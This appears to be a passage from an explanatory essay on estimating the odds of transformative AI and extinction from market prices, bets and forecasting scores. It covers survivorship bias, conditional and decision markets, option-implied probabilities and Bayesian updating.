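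The terms reveal a pessimist's beliefs only if the pessimist can't borrow more cheaply and has no other reason to bet. Yudkowsky had another reason, which he asked Caplan to announce: he was trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to keep the world from ending.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second wager, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn 250 dollars and will receive 500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to a real interest rate of at least 19 percent a year. If Colbourn could earn a real 2 percent a year on the money, he would need to put the chance of doom at about 46 percent to expect to break even. But he also cares about publicity. He made a larger bet of the same kind, and in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not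 kill us*, he says he wants to show how serious he is and that a smaller sum wouldn't have the same impact.

Caplan adds that, of the people he has met who fear AI doom, none claim to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks they would if they took their view seriously. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and someone who gives survival even a 50 percent chance still has to plan to repay the debt.

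### Who guarantees the payment?

The optimist in a prepaid bet has to trust someone who expects never to repay. If Caplan thought there was a 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky would default in 2030, he would expect to receive 160 dollars instead of 200, and his expected return would fall from 5.5 to 3.7 percent a year. The pessimist could put the money in a locked account as security, but the reason for taking the money was to spend it before the end of the world. A house would be better security, because the pessimist could keep living in it, but a bank would also lend against a house, probably on better terms.

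These bets therefore tend to be small and private. The two sides negotiate terms once, and nobody else can push them toward a better estimate.

A bet on events that people survive is easier to settle. Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the economy but doesn't know whether for better or worse, made a different bet with Caplan. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* reports that Karnofsky wins 5,000 dollars if Caplan considers it plausible that one of several dramatic changes has happened by the end of 2044. One involves a fourfold rise in world output. If Karnofsky shared fully in that growth and $\gamma$ were 1, his winnings would be worth as much to him as 1,250 dollars would be without it. The bet also combines good and bad outcomes, so its odds couldn't separate aligned from unaligned AI even if thousands of people traded it.

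Commentators have proposed catastrophe contracts for larger sums. A client would pay a bank a yearly premium and receive a large payment after an AI catastrophe, but the bank might not survive the catastrophe. Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, reduce this problem because investors hand over the money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens. But someone still has to confirm the disaster and release the money, so the contract can cover only disasters that leave working courts and banks. The contract's price would also overstate the chance of the disaster if investors expected to be poorer afterward.

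### Forecasts without money

Metaculus avoids the problem of worthless winnings because its forecasters compete for scores. But the track-record problem also distorts their incentives when they report forecasts.

Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithmic rule, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Under this rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and anything less scores below 0. The rule is "proper", meaning forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

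That guarantee fails if some outcomes never produce a score. In the three-future example, investors give the ordinary future 70 percent, aligned AI 20 percent and extinction 10 percent. A forecaster with the same beliefs should put the chance of transformative AI at 30 percent. Suppose they report $q$ and care only about scores they live to see. Their expected score is

$$0.2\ln q + 0.7\ln(1-q)$$

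The extinction term is missing because nobody calculates a score there. The expression is highest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{0.2}{q} = \frac{0.7}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 22\%$$

If the forecaster also received a score after extinction, the 0.2 would become 0.3 and the best report would be 30 percent. The lower number is the chance of aligned AI among futures that people survive, so the scoring rule leaves out the same futures as market prices do.

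The incentive is stronger when the question is about extinction itself. The expected score is then $0.9\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0$. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1 percent. If humanity survived, a forecaster who reported 0.1 percent would earn 99.9 points under its Baseline score, and one who honestly reported 10 percent would earn 85. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a forecaster who half-jokingly advised others to give the lowest possible probability for this reason, and suggests that some people may follow such advice.

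A 2024 Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, sets its threshold above zero. Survivors could in principle resolve it as YES, though doing so would probably not be a priority. Its 76 forecasters put the chance at 2 percent. About 1,800 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance to extinction from any cause on an older question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). Both numbers could be right, since a few thousand people could survive an AI catastrophe, but the difference probably comes from who answered each question.

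Most of these forecasters won't be alive in 2100 to see their scores, so many may report what they think even though the scoring rule gives them no reason to. Some forecasting tournaments instead reward people for predicting what another skilled group will say. This lets the organizers award prizes immediately, but it also rewards guessing the consensus even when the consensus is wrong.

Another workaround is to have survivors judge the forecasts. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* estimate of AI risk in 2023, the creator plans to poll experts in 2100. The market had 17 traders and stood at 38 percent. But survival is itself evidence about the risk. Suppose traders think the right figure was equally likely to be 10 or 60 percent, which averages 35 percent. People survive 90 percent of the time in the first case and 40 percent in the second,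 so survivors are more likely to be in the first. If the experts learn which figure was right, traders should expect the experts' answer to average only about 25 percent.

### Contracts that apply only under a condition

A conditional contract counts only if some condition holds. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of a contract on whether a blogger will come out against aspartame, an artificial sweetener, if the blogger gives up their pseudonym. If the contract costs 12 cents and the blogger stays pseudonymous, the buyer gets the 12 cents back. If the blogger gives up the pseudonym, the contract pays 1 dollar if they come out against aspartame and nothing if they don't. Because of the refund, traders have to think only about futures in which the condition holds.

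Traders can build the same bet from simple claims. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, uses the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. One claim pays a dollar if the troops move and war follows, and another pays a dollar if the troops move, whether or not war follows. Dividing the price of the first by the price of the second gives the market's probability of war given that the troops move.

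Such contracts can remove one of the distortions in ordinary prices. Suppose the buyer pays the price $q$ on the settlement date, and only if condition $C$ holds, in return for a payment $x$. A fair price satisfies

$$q\,E[m \mid C] = E[m\,x \mid C]$$

If the SDF is the same in every future that meets the condition, it cancels, and $q$ is the expected payment. In the three-future example, a contract on the AI firm's payment given aligned AI would have a price of 500, whether a dollar in that future was worth 25 cents or 1 cent, and whether the chance of extinction was 10 percent or 40 percent.

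However, the SDF varies if the condition covers both aligned AI and extinction. A contract on the firm's payment given "transformative AI" would also cost 500, because the buyer wouldn't care about outcomes in which humanity goes extinct. A contract on whether humanity survives transformative AI would cost a full dollar. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* avoids confusion by making survival an explicit condition. The market cancels all bets if AI has clearly killed everyone, and otherwise traders choose among explanations such as a moratorium, an AI winter and benign superintelligence. Its prices therefore don't measure how likely survival is.

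### Evidence is not effect

Even a perfectly priced conditional contract can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would achieve. Suppose progress in AI is equally likely to be slow or fast. Fast progress is more profitable, but slow progress gives researchers more time, so AI turns out aligned 80 percent of the time if progress is slow and 20 percent if it is fast. Suppose also that people survive unaligned AI and keep their shares, and that a dollar is worth the same in every future.

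| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average given the condition | Average if someone could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's value with aligned AI | 200 | 600 | 280 | 400 |
| Firm's value with unaligned AI | 150 | 400 | 350 | 275 |

If AI turns out aligned, there is an 80 percent chance that progress was slow, so the conditional contract costs 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 600 = 280. If it turns out unaligned, progress was probably fast, and the contract costs 350. Alignment makes the firm more valuable at either speed, but the contract for aligned AI is 70 cheaper because aligned AI is more likely to come with slow progress, which lowers the firm's value. If someone could make AI aligned without changing the speed of progress, the firm's expected value would be 400, which is 125 more than if AI were certain to be unaligned.

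Real markets produce similar puzzles. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, traders bet on whether AI will reduce the human population to under 5,000 before 2100. The market listed a 45 percent chance if, before 2050, people shut down an AI for seeking power, and 13 percent if they didn't. Only two people had traded, so the numbers mean little. But even a careful trader might give a higher number after a shutdown, because it would prove that dangerous AI systems existed. The higher number wouldn't be a reason to leave such systems running.

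Forecasters often want this kind of evidence. The Manifold question came from *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study based on interviews with 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters. The study aimed to find the events that would most change people's estimates of extinction risk. Someone who wants to know how worried to be after a shutdown should look at the probability given a shutdown. The difference between evidence and effect matters when someone uses the price to decide what to do.

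### Hanson's decision markets

Hanson has argued since 1999 that institutions should use conditional prices to make decisions. Traders would estimate some agreed measure of success under each option, and the institution would choose the option with the highest price. He calls government by this method futarchy. Its attraction is that anyone with relevant knowledge can profit by revealing it through trades. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson proposed starting with markets that estimate the share prices of Fortune 500 companies if their chief executives leave, and guessed that setting them up would cost about $1 million. People could clearly see whether an executive had left and would soon see the result, so the markets could build a track record.

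Critics object that these prices are confounded, meaning that a third factor can influence both the decision and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* used an imagined presidential election to show how a society that followed such prices could make the wrong choice. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight compared the markets to observational studies in medicine, in which researchers can mistake a sign of illness for its cause.

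Dynomight later turned the objection into a game with two coins, and another blogger, Bolton Bailey, ran it with real traders. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market. A day before the markets close, the organizer reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. After the close, the organizer flips only the coin with the higher closing price, pays 1 dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone in the other market.

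Coin B is slightly worse, but before the announcement its contracts traded far above coin A's because buyers could hardly lose. If B turns out to be the good kind, its price rises, the organizer flips it and the contract pays. If B is the bad kind, its price collapses and buyers get a refund.

In this version the prices correct themselves before the decision. Dynomight therefore proposed another, in which every day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer settles the markets at once and an equal chance of revealing coin B. Half the time the settlement comes first, and B pays with a 59 percent chance. Half the time the announcement comes first, and B counts only if it is the good kind. The fair price of B is

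$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times 0.59}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.59} \approx 0.74$$

This is well above coin A's 60 cents, so an early settlement makes the organizer flip the worse coin. The loss here is only one percentage point, but the same rules would favor coin B even if its chance of being good were only 45 percent.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts these results but argues that the prices are wrong because traders set them before new information arrives, while the decision is made after it. He proposes letting insiders trade, announcing the time of the decision just beforehand, and using the prices from that moment. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as a third option each time. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructs a case in which a board knows more than traders and the prices wrongly favor keeping a chief executive, but he says such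 reversals are rare across the other cases he tried.

Hanson's timing rules work if the decision-makers act only on what traders already know. That is easier to arrange for a vote on a published proposal than for a board with private information. For more protection, the institution could promise to roll two dice and, if both show one, choose its policy by flipping a coin. Contracts that count only in that case would measure the policy's effect, because a coin flip isn't evidence about anything else. But traders would get a refund 35 times out of 36, so they would have little reason to do careful research unless the stakes were large.

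Hanson's more modest suggestion is to reject 5 percent of accepted proposals at random. One of his readers asked whether the contracts would then have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They probably would. If a proposal has a 95 percent chance of approval before the random step, only about half of its rejections would be random, and the other half could still reflect bad news about the proposal.

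Nobody can flip a coin to decide whether AI will be aligned, so these remedies can't produce an unbiased price for the effect of alignment. A government could use them for something it controls, such as a safety rule for AI laboratories, but it would also have to choose a measure of success that includes the people who might die. Suppose that world output, if humanity survives, would be 110 with the rule and 120 without it, and that the rule would cut the chance of extinction from 20 percent to 1 percent. Contracts on output would cost 110 with the rule and 120 without it, even if the government decided by coin flip, because traders ignore futures in which they can't collect. Counting output as zero after extinction gives an expected output of about 109 with the rule and 96 without it.

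## How should a forecaster correct for selection?

A forecaster can undo part of the selection by working backward from prices. With some assumptions about profits and the usefulness of money, the forecaster can infer the relative odds that investors give to the futures in which people are alive to spend their money. The forecaster has to get the chance of being alive from another source.

### The procedure

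Suppose a forecaster sees only the two prices in the three-future example, 95 for the AI firm's share and 0.75 for the bond, and wants to recover investors' beliefs. The steps are:

1. List the futures. Here they are the ordinary future, aligned AI and extinction.
2. Write down what each claim pays in each future, and how much a dollar is worth there. The firm pays 100 in the ordinary future and 500 under aligned AI, where a dollar is worth a quarter as much. After extinction a dollar is worth nothing, so the payments there don't matter.
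3. Find the risk-neutral probabilities that fit the prices. The share costs as much as 126.7 bonds. If $n$ is the risk-neutral probability of aligned AI, then $100(1-n) + 500n = 126.7$, so $n$ is 6.7 percent. Aligned AI accounts for that fraction of the bond's price.
4. Convert to real-world odds. The risk-neutral odds of aligned AI are 1 to 14. Dividing by the relative SDF of 0.25 gives 4 to 14, or a 22 percent chance among futures that people survive.
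5. Multiply by a survival probability from outside the market. If it is 90 percent, aligned AI has a 20 percent chance overall and the ordinary future has 70 percent. Adding the 10 percent chance of extinction, which in this example only AI can cause, gives 30 percent for transformative AI.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions, and report the range.

A forecaster who stopped after the third step would report 6.7 percent, less than a quarter of the right answer.

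The fifth step actually requires the probability that money will still matter, which equals the survival probability only if extinction is the only future with an SDF of zero. If the forecaster also assigns a 5 percent chance to post-scarcity, the futures in which money matters have a combined probability of 85 percent. Aligned AI without post-scarcity then has a 19 percent chance, and transformative AI as a whole has a 34 percent chance.

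### Can prices supply the survival probability too?

In this example, we can correctly calculate the probability of extinction without the outside source only because we know both SDFs exactly. The bond's price consists of 0.70 from the ordinary future and 0.05 from aligned AI. Dividing each part by the SDF in that future gives probabilities of 70 and 20 percent, which leaves 10 percent for extinction. The table shows how the answer changes if we get one SDF slightly wrong.

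| SDF, ordinary future | SDF, aligned AI | Ordinary future | Aligned AI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 70% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 73.7% | 20% | 6.3% |

Changing the SDF under aligned AI from 0.25 to 0.20 halves the inferred chance of extinction, although both prices are the same. Extinction gets whatever probability is left over, so any error elsewhere in the calculation changes it. The last row is just as worrying, because if the payments are ten years away, an SDF of 0.95 instead of 1 means only that investors are about half a percentage point a year more impatient, and nobody can measure impatience that precisely.

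The calculation can at least show when assumptions are inconsistent. For example, an SDF of 0.10 under aligned AI would require a 50 percent chance of aligned AI on top of the 70 percent chance of the ordinary future, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100 percent.

The odds among surviving futures are less sensitive to the assumed SDF. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the chance of aligned AI in the fourth step from 22 to 26 percent. The procedure relies on prices only for these odds because, under the price-ratio identity that Andrews and Farboodi derive, the ratio of two prices contains no direct information about the other futures.

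### How wide should the range be?

The result depends on both the assumed profits and the assumed worth of money. This table gives the chance of aligned AI among surviving futures, calculated from the same two prices.

| Relative SDF under aligned AI | Firm pays 300 | Firm pays 500 | Firm pays 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 42% | 23% |

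If every cell is plausible and the outside survival probability could be anywhere from 80 to 99 percent, the chance of transformative AI is between 7 and 68 percent, a range so wide that market prices add little to the forecast.

But the cells aren't equally plausible. A bigger boom should both raise the firm's profits and make money less useful, so a payment of 300 fits better with an SDF of 0.5, and a payment of 1,000 with 0.1. Those two cells and the middle one all lie between 22 and 24 percent, though they agree so closely partly because of the numbers we chose. The range for transformative AI then shrinks to between 23 and 39 percent, and nearly all of that range comes from the survival probability. So it is better to describe a few complete scenarios than to vary each assumption separately, but the forecaster has to defend the claim that higher profits come with less useful money, which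 might not hold if the boom's gains went to a small group.

Share prices are also noisy. In the example, a 5 percent rise in the share price raises the chance of aligned AI among surviving futures from 22 to 26 percent, and a 5 percent fall lowers it to 18 percent. Real AI shares often move much more than that in a week. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $110.76 on December 1, 2026, after briefly trading below $83 the week before. An average price over several weeks is less likely to reflect a passing panic.

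### How economists do this for inflation

Economists have already done most of this for a more familiar risk, high inflation. *How Likely Is an Inflation Disaster?* (Hilscher, Raviv and Reis, 2025) uses options that pay out when inflation is high to estimate the probability that US inflation will average more than 4 percent a year over a five-year period starting five years ahead. During the 2021–23 rise in inflation, a simple reading of ten-year option prices gave a median probability of 14.0 percent. Three corrections lowered it to 4.2 percent.

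The first correction is for the units of payment. The options pay in dollars, which buy less after high inflation, so traders pay less for them and the probability read directly from their prices is too low. In Reis's slides on the method, inflation runs 3 percentage points a year higher than expected for ten years. Prices end up about 35 percent higher than expected, so the forecaster multiplies the probability by 1.35. The median correction factor for 2021–23 was 1.24.

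The second correction is for timing. A ten-year option can pay out because of very high inflation in the next two years, even if inflation is normal afterward. Hilscher and colleagues compared options with different maturities to work out how long traders expected high inflation to last. This correction had the largest effect, with a median of 0.38.

The third corrects for the SDF. High inflation often comes with a weak economy, when people value an extra dollar more, so option prices overstate its probability. The slides express the average SDF in an inflation disaster, relative to normal times, as

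$$1 + (m-1)\,p$$

where $m$ is the relative SDF if the economy also slumps and $p$ is the chance that it does. If a slump tripled the worth of a dollar and came with a quarter of inflation disasters, the average would be 1.5, and the forecaster would multiply the probability by about 0.67. The actual median was 0.66. To estimate this correction, Hilscher and colleagues used the history of inflation and economic growth in eighteen countries. A dataset that Hilscher, Raviv and Reis updated in May 2026 gives risk-neutral probabilities, so a forecaster who uses it still has to make this correction.

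AI forecasts need all three corrections. The third is much harder for AI because no country has been through an AI boom or takeover, so a forecaster has to assume the SDF instead of estimating it. AI forecasts also need the survival step, which Hilscher and colleagues could leave out because people live through inflation.

### What do options on AI shares imply?

A share price is a kind of average, so it can stay still while investors become much more worried or hopeful about extreme outcomes. Hilscher and colleagues found that this happened with inflation in 2021. Policymakers concluded that expectations were stable because average expected inflation barely moved, but option prices showed a growing fear of very high inflation. Options on AI shares could reveal a similar change in the odds of an AI boom.

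A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike. If the strike is $275 and the share is worth $300 when the option expires, the option is worth $25. If the share is worth less than $275, the option is worthless.

A pair of call options works almost like a bet. If a trader buys a call with a strike of $275 and sells one with a strike of $280, the pair pays $5 if the share ends above $280 and nothing if it ends below $275. In a forum discussion about what market prices implied about AI, one commenter looked up such a pair for Nvidia, expiring on December 18, 2026. Nvidia shares then cost about $124. The $275 call cost $15 and the $280 call cost $14.50, so the trader would pay 50 cents for a chance to receive $5. The commenter hesitantly concluded that the market-implied chance of Nvidia reaching roughly $280 was about 10 percent.

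The first correction is for interest. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a safe dollar due in about two years would have cost about 92 cents, so the risk-neutral probability was 11 percent. This is the probability that Nvidia ends above $280 among futures in which the option's owner is alive and gets paid, with each future weighted by how much a dollar is worth in it. It doesn't measure how likely those futures are as a group.

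Converting the option-implied probability to a real-world one requires a guess about who will be rich if Nvidia soars. If a dollar would be worth half as much to investors in that case, the probability is 20 percent. If AI has displaced them and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much, it is 8 percent. As van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020) point out in *Is The United States A Lucky Survivor*, nobody can recover real-world probabilities from option prices without assumptions about investors' attitude to risk. The options also pay in dollars, so a forecaster would need to know what inflation would be if Nvidia soars. Hilscher and colleagues note that adjusting for inflation is easy for inflation options, because their payout reveals it, but not for other kinds.

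Quoted prices add further error. Few people trade options with such high strikes, and the last trades in two of them may have happened at different times. If the $275 call had cost 25 cents less, the commenter's answer would have been 5 percent instead of 10. Using strikes further apart reduces this problem, but the pair then behaves less like a simple bet.

The biggest difficulty is inferring the chance of an AI boom from Nvidia's share price. Suppose a dollar is worth the same in every future, and Nvidia would pass $280 in 80 percent of futures with an AI boom by the end of 2026. If it would also pass $280 in 5 percent of other futures, the 11 percent figure implies an 8 percent chance of a boom. If it would do so in 10 percent of other futures, the chance is only 1.4 percent. The 10 percent assumption is quite reasonable, because the Black-Scholes formula, the standard model of option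 prices, gives close to the observed price of the $280 call without any special allowance for AI if Nvidia's volatility is 55 percent a year.

We can set an upper limit on the probability of an AI boom without knowing how Nvidia would do in an ordinary future. Suppose a boom would have multiplied Nvidia's share price by ten, to $1,240, by the expiry date. The $280 call would then have paid $960. Since the call cost only $14.50, the risk-neutral probability of such a boom was at most about 1.6 percent, even if the call would be worthless in every other future. Among surviving futures, the real-world limit is about 6 percent with a relative SDF of 0.25, and about 14 percent with 0.1. So investors did not confidently expect an enormous boom by the end of 2026 with Nvidia's shareholders among the winners, though they may have expected one in the 2030s, or one whose profits went elsewhere.

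Nvidia closed at $154.57 on December 1, 2026, about 34 percent below its record close in October, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026). To reach $275 by December 18, the stock would have to rise 78 percent in less than three weeks, so both options will almost certainly expire worthless. This is weak evidence against the 10 percent figure, because an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

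The recent fall also shows that the share may reveal little about AI progress. The Business Times attributes November's drop in AI shares to worries about circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia, and Democratic gains in the midterm elections. All three would have lowered the chance of reaching $280, regardless of when investors expected transformative AI to arrive.

Options work best over short periods, when the corrections are smallest. Hilscher and colleagues note that share options almost always expire within a year. Most forecasters would put the chance of survival over a year or two so close to 100 percent that the fifth step hardly changes the result. That step could matter a great deal over thirty years, but there are no thirty-year options on Nvidia.

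### When should a price change an estimate of extinction risk?

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move:

$$\text{new odds of high risk} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{price} \mid \text{high risk})}{P(\text{price} \mid \text{low risk})}$$

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares the probabilities the forecaster would have given to seeing the price if the risk were high and if it were low. If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the price shouldn't change the estimate.

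In the three-future example, the share costs 126.7 bonds whether extinction risk is 10 or 40 percent, as long as the relative odds of the other futures stay the same. A forecaster who considered those two levels of risk equally likely before seeing that ratio should still consider them equally likely afterward, and shouldn't be reassured when AI shares outperform the market.

A relative price can indirectly inform an estimate of extinction risk if the forecaster has a theory that links that risk to something the price does reveal. Suppose the forecaster puts the risk at 20 percent if AI progress is fast and 5 percent if it is slow, and initially considers the two equally likely, so the overall estimate is 12.5 percent. The share then rises relative to the bond, and the forecaster thinks this had a 60 percent chance of happening with fast progress and a 20 percent chance with slow progress.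 The odds of fast progress therefore rise to 3 to 1, and the estimate of extinction risk rises to about 16 percent. The whole increase depends on the forecaster's view that fast progress is more dangerous, so someone who thought both speeds equally dangerous would not change their estimate after seeing the same price.

The price of a single bond depends on extinction risk, so it can be direct evidence, but it is weak evidence because other things also affect the price. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is either 0.1 or 1 percent, and investors know which. Suppose also that the forecaster estimates the thirty-year real yield would be 1 percent without any extinction risk, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The forecaster should then expect a yield of about 1.1 percent in the low-risk case and 2 percent in the high-risk case. The actual US yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent,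 almost exactly halfway between them. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so a forecaster who gave the high-risk case a 10 percent chance beforehand should still give it about 10 percent.

A yield of 3 percent would have been more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 3.7. But a price can only reflect what investors know. If there were only an even chance that investors had noticed the risk, and they behaved as though it was low if they hadn't, the ratio would fall to 2.3.

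### Outside forecasts that already assume survival

The fifth step goes wrong if the outside number measures something other than what the forecaster wants to estimate. In the three-future example, people who earn scores only if they survive have a reason to report 22 percent for transformative AI, even though they believe 30 percent. A forecaster who mistook the 22 percent for their actual belief and subtracted a 10 percent chance of extinction would give aligned AI a 12 percent chance. But the 22 percent already leaves out extinction, so the forecaster should multiply it by the 90 percent chance of survival, which gives the correct 20 percent.

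Averaging causes a similar error. Suppose one source gives a 22 percent chance of transformative AI among surviving futures and another gives 30 percent among all futures. The two estimates are consistent, but a forecaster who averaged them would report 26 percent, which is wrong for both questions.

Surveys often ask about a different condition, namely how likely extinction is if advanced AI arrives. The 10 percent median from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers was a number of this kind, although the question also covered severe disempowerment. A forecaster can't simply subtract it from 100 percent to get a survival probability, because advanced AI might not arrive. Let $c$ be the chance of aligned AI among surviving futures, and $u$ the share of transformative AI that ends in extinction. If AI is the only possible cause of extinction, the chance of transformative AI is

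$$T = \frac{c}{1 - u(1-c)}$$

With $c$ at 22.2 percent, the results are:

| Share of transformative AI that ends in extinction | Transformative AI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 2% |
| 33.3% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 36% | 18% |

Market prices and a survey can complement each other. The prices help estimate how likely aligned AI is compared with business as usual, and the survey helps estimate how often AI goes wrong. They are less useful together if the survey's respondents based their answers on market prices, because the forecaster would then be counting the same evidence twice.

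### Why backtests can't check the survival step

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and compares the results with what happened. It could test whether the third and fourth steps give accurate probabilities for recessions or inflation, but it can't test the fifth step because of the track-record problem. A survival probability of 100 percent would score best in every backtest, so a forecaster relying on backtests would be tempted to drop the step that most needs an outside check.

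Financial economists have studied a milder form of this problem for decades. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) points out that studies of past returns include only investments that lasted long enough to enter the data. In the paper's model, share prices move randomly, and a market disappears if prices ever fall to a certain level. The higher this level, the more the surviving markets' returns overstate what investors could have expected (Goetzmann, 2000, *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*).

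Suppose many stock markets start at 100, and each year every market has an equal chance of rising or falling by 50 percent, so the average return is zero. After two years, a quarter of the markets stand at 225, half at 75 and a quarter at 25. Now suppose a market closes permanently if it falls below some level, and a researcher later averages the markets that are still open.

| Markets close below | Average of surviving markets after two years |
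|---|---|
| No closures | 100 |
| 40 | 125 |
| 60 | 150 |
| 80 | 225 |

When the closing level is 60, every surviving market gained 50 percent in the first year, because the ones that lost 50 percent closed. In the second year the survivors gained nothing on average. Brown and colleagues also report higher average returns near the beginning of a surviving market's history than near the end. A researcher could mistake this pattern for a real tendency of high returns to fade.

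Survival can also make recoveries look more reliable than they were. Goetzmann gives the example of British shares, which plunged in the early 1970s and then recovered. Much of the evidence that high dividend yields predict good returns in Britain comes from that episode, but nobody knows whether the recovery was ever certain. A forecaster who finds that shares have always bounced back after a technology scare is similarly relying on data from markets that recovered.

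Researchers disagree about how much selection distorts stock returns. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected data on 39 markets and found that US share prices, excluding dividends, rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, compared with a median of 0.8 percent in other countries. The median may exaggerate how unusual the US was, because it counts small markets as much as large ones. Goetzmann reports that a world index without the US, weighted by the size of each economy, rose by 3.39 percent a year. He concludes that the gap between the US and this index is too small to explain why shares have beaten safe assets by so much.

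Li and Xu (2002) argue in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* that survival bias in US data is probably small, because a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance that the market would fail. If failure wipes out investors and is equally likely every year, the surviving record overstates the expected return by roughly the yearly chance of failure. An overstatement of 2 percentage points a year would then mean the US market had only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

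But a crash can distort the record without closing the market. *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025) estimates that survivorship explains about a third of the extra return that US shares earned over the past century. In the 2020 version, which used data from 55 countries, this was about 2 of the 6 percentage points a year. Part of the 2 points came from the US avoiding crashes that could have happened. The rest came from investors gradually learning that American crashes were rarer than they had feared, which raised share prices.

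Li and Xu argue that selection has not greatly biased US stock returns, because a large bias would require a high chance of market failure, which they find implausible. That reasoning can't rule out a large bias for AI, because people who fear AI believe the chance of failure is high. If the yearly chance of extinction were 2 percent, a long record of returns would overstate what investors should have expected by about 2 percentage points a year, and the bias would not be visible in the record.

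Economists can reduce the bias in stock returns by collecting data on countries that did badly. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O’Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run?*, assembled returns from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019, and estimated that a diversified investor has a 12 percent chance of losing money after inflation over thirty years. Van Binsbergen and colleagues go further and let an investor judge the risk in one country partly from crashes in others. They define a crash as a year in which shares lose more than 30 percent. In a simple version of their model, the investor estimates the yearly chance of a crash as

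$$\frac{a + \text{crashes observed in the country}}{a + b + \text{years observed}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ summarize the experience of all the countries, as though the investor had already seen $a$ crashes and $b$ years without one. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 23, a country with no crashes in 100 years gets an estimate of 1.6 percent a year instead of zero.

van Binsbergen and colleagues could learn $a$ and $b$ from places like Argentina, which was among the ten richest countries around 1920 and then stagnated. Nobody has a sample of other civilizations that built advanced AI, including those that died out. A forecaster who used this formula for extinction would have to make up $a$ and $b$, and with no extinctions in the record, the choice of $a$ would determine whether the answer was large or small.
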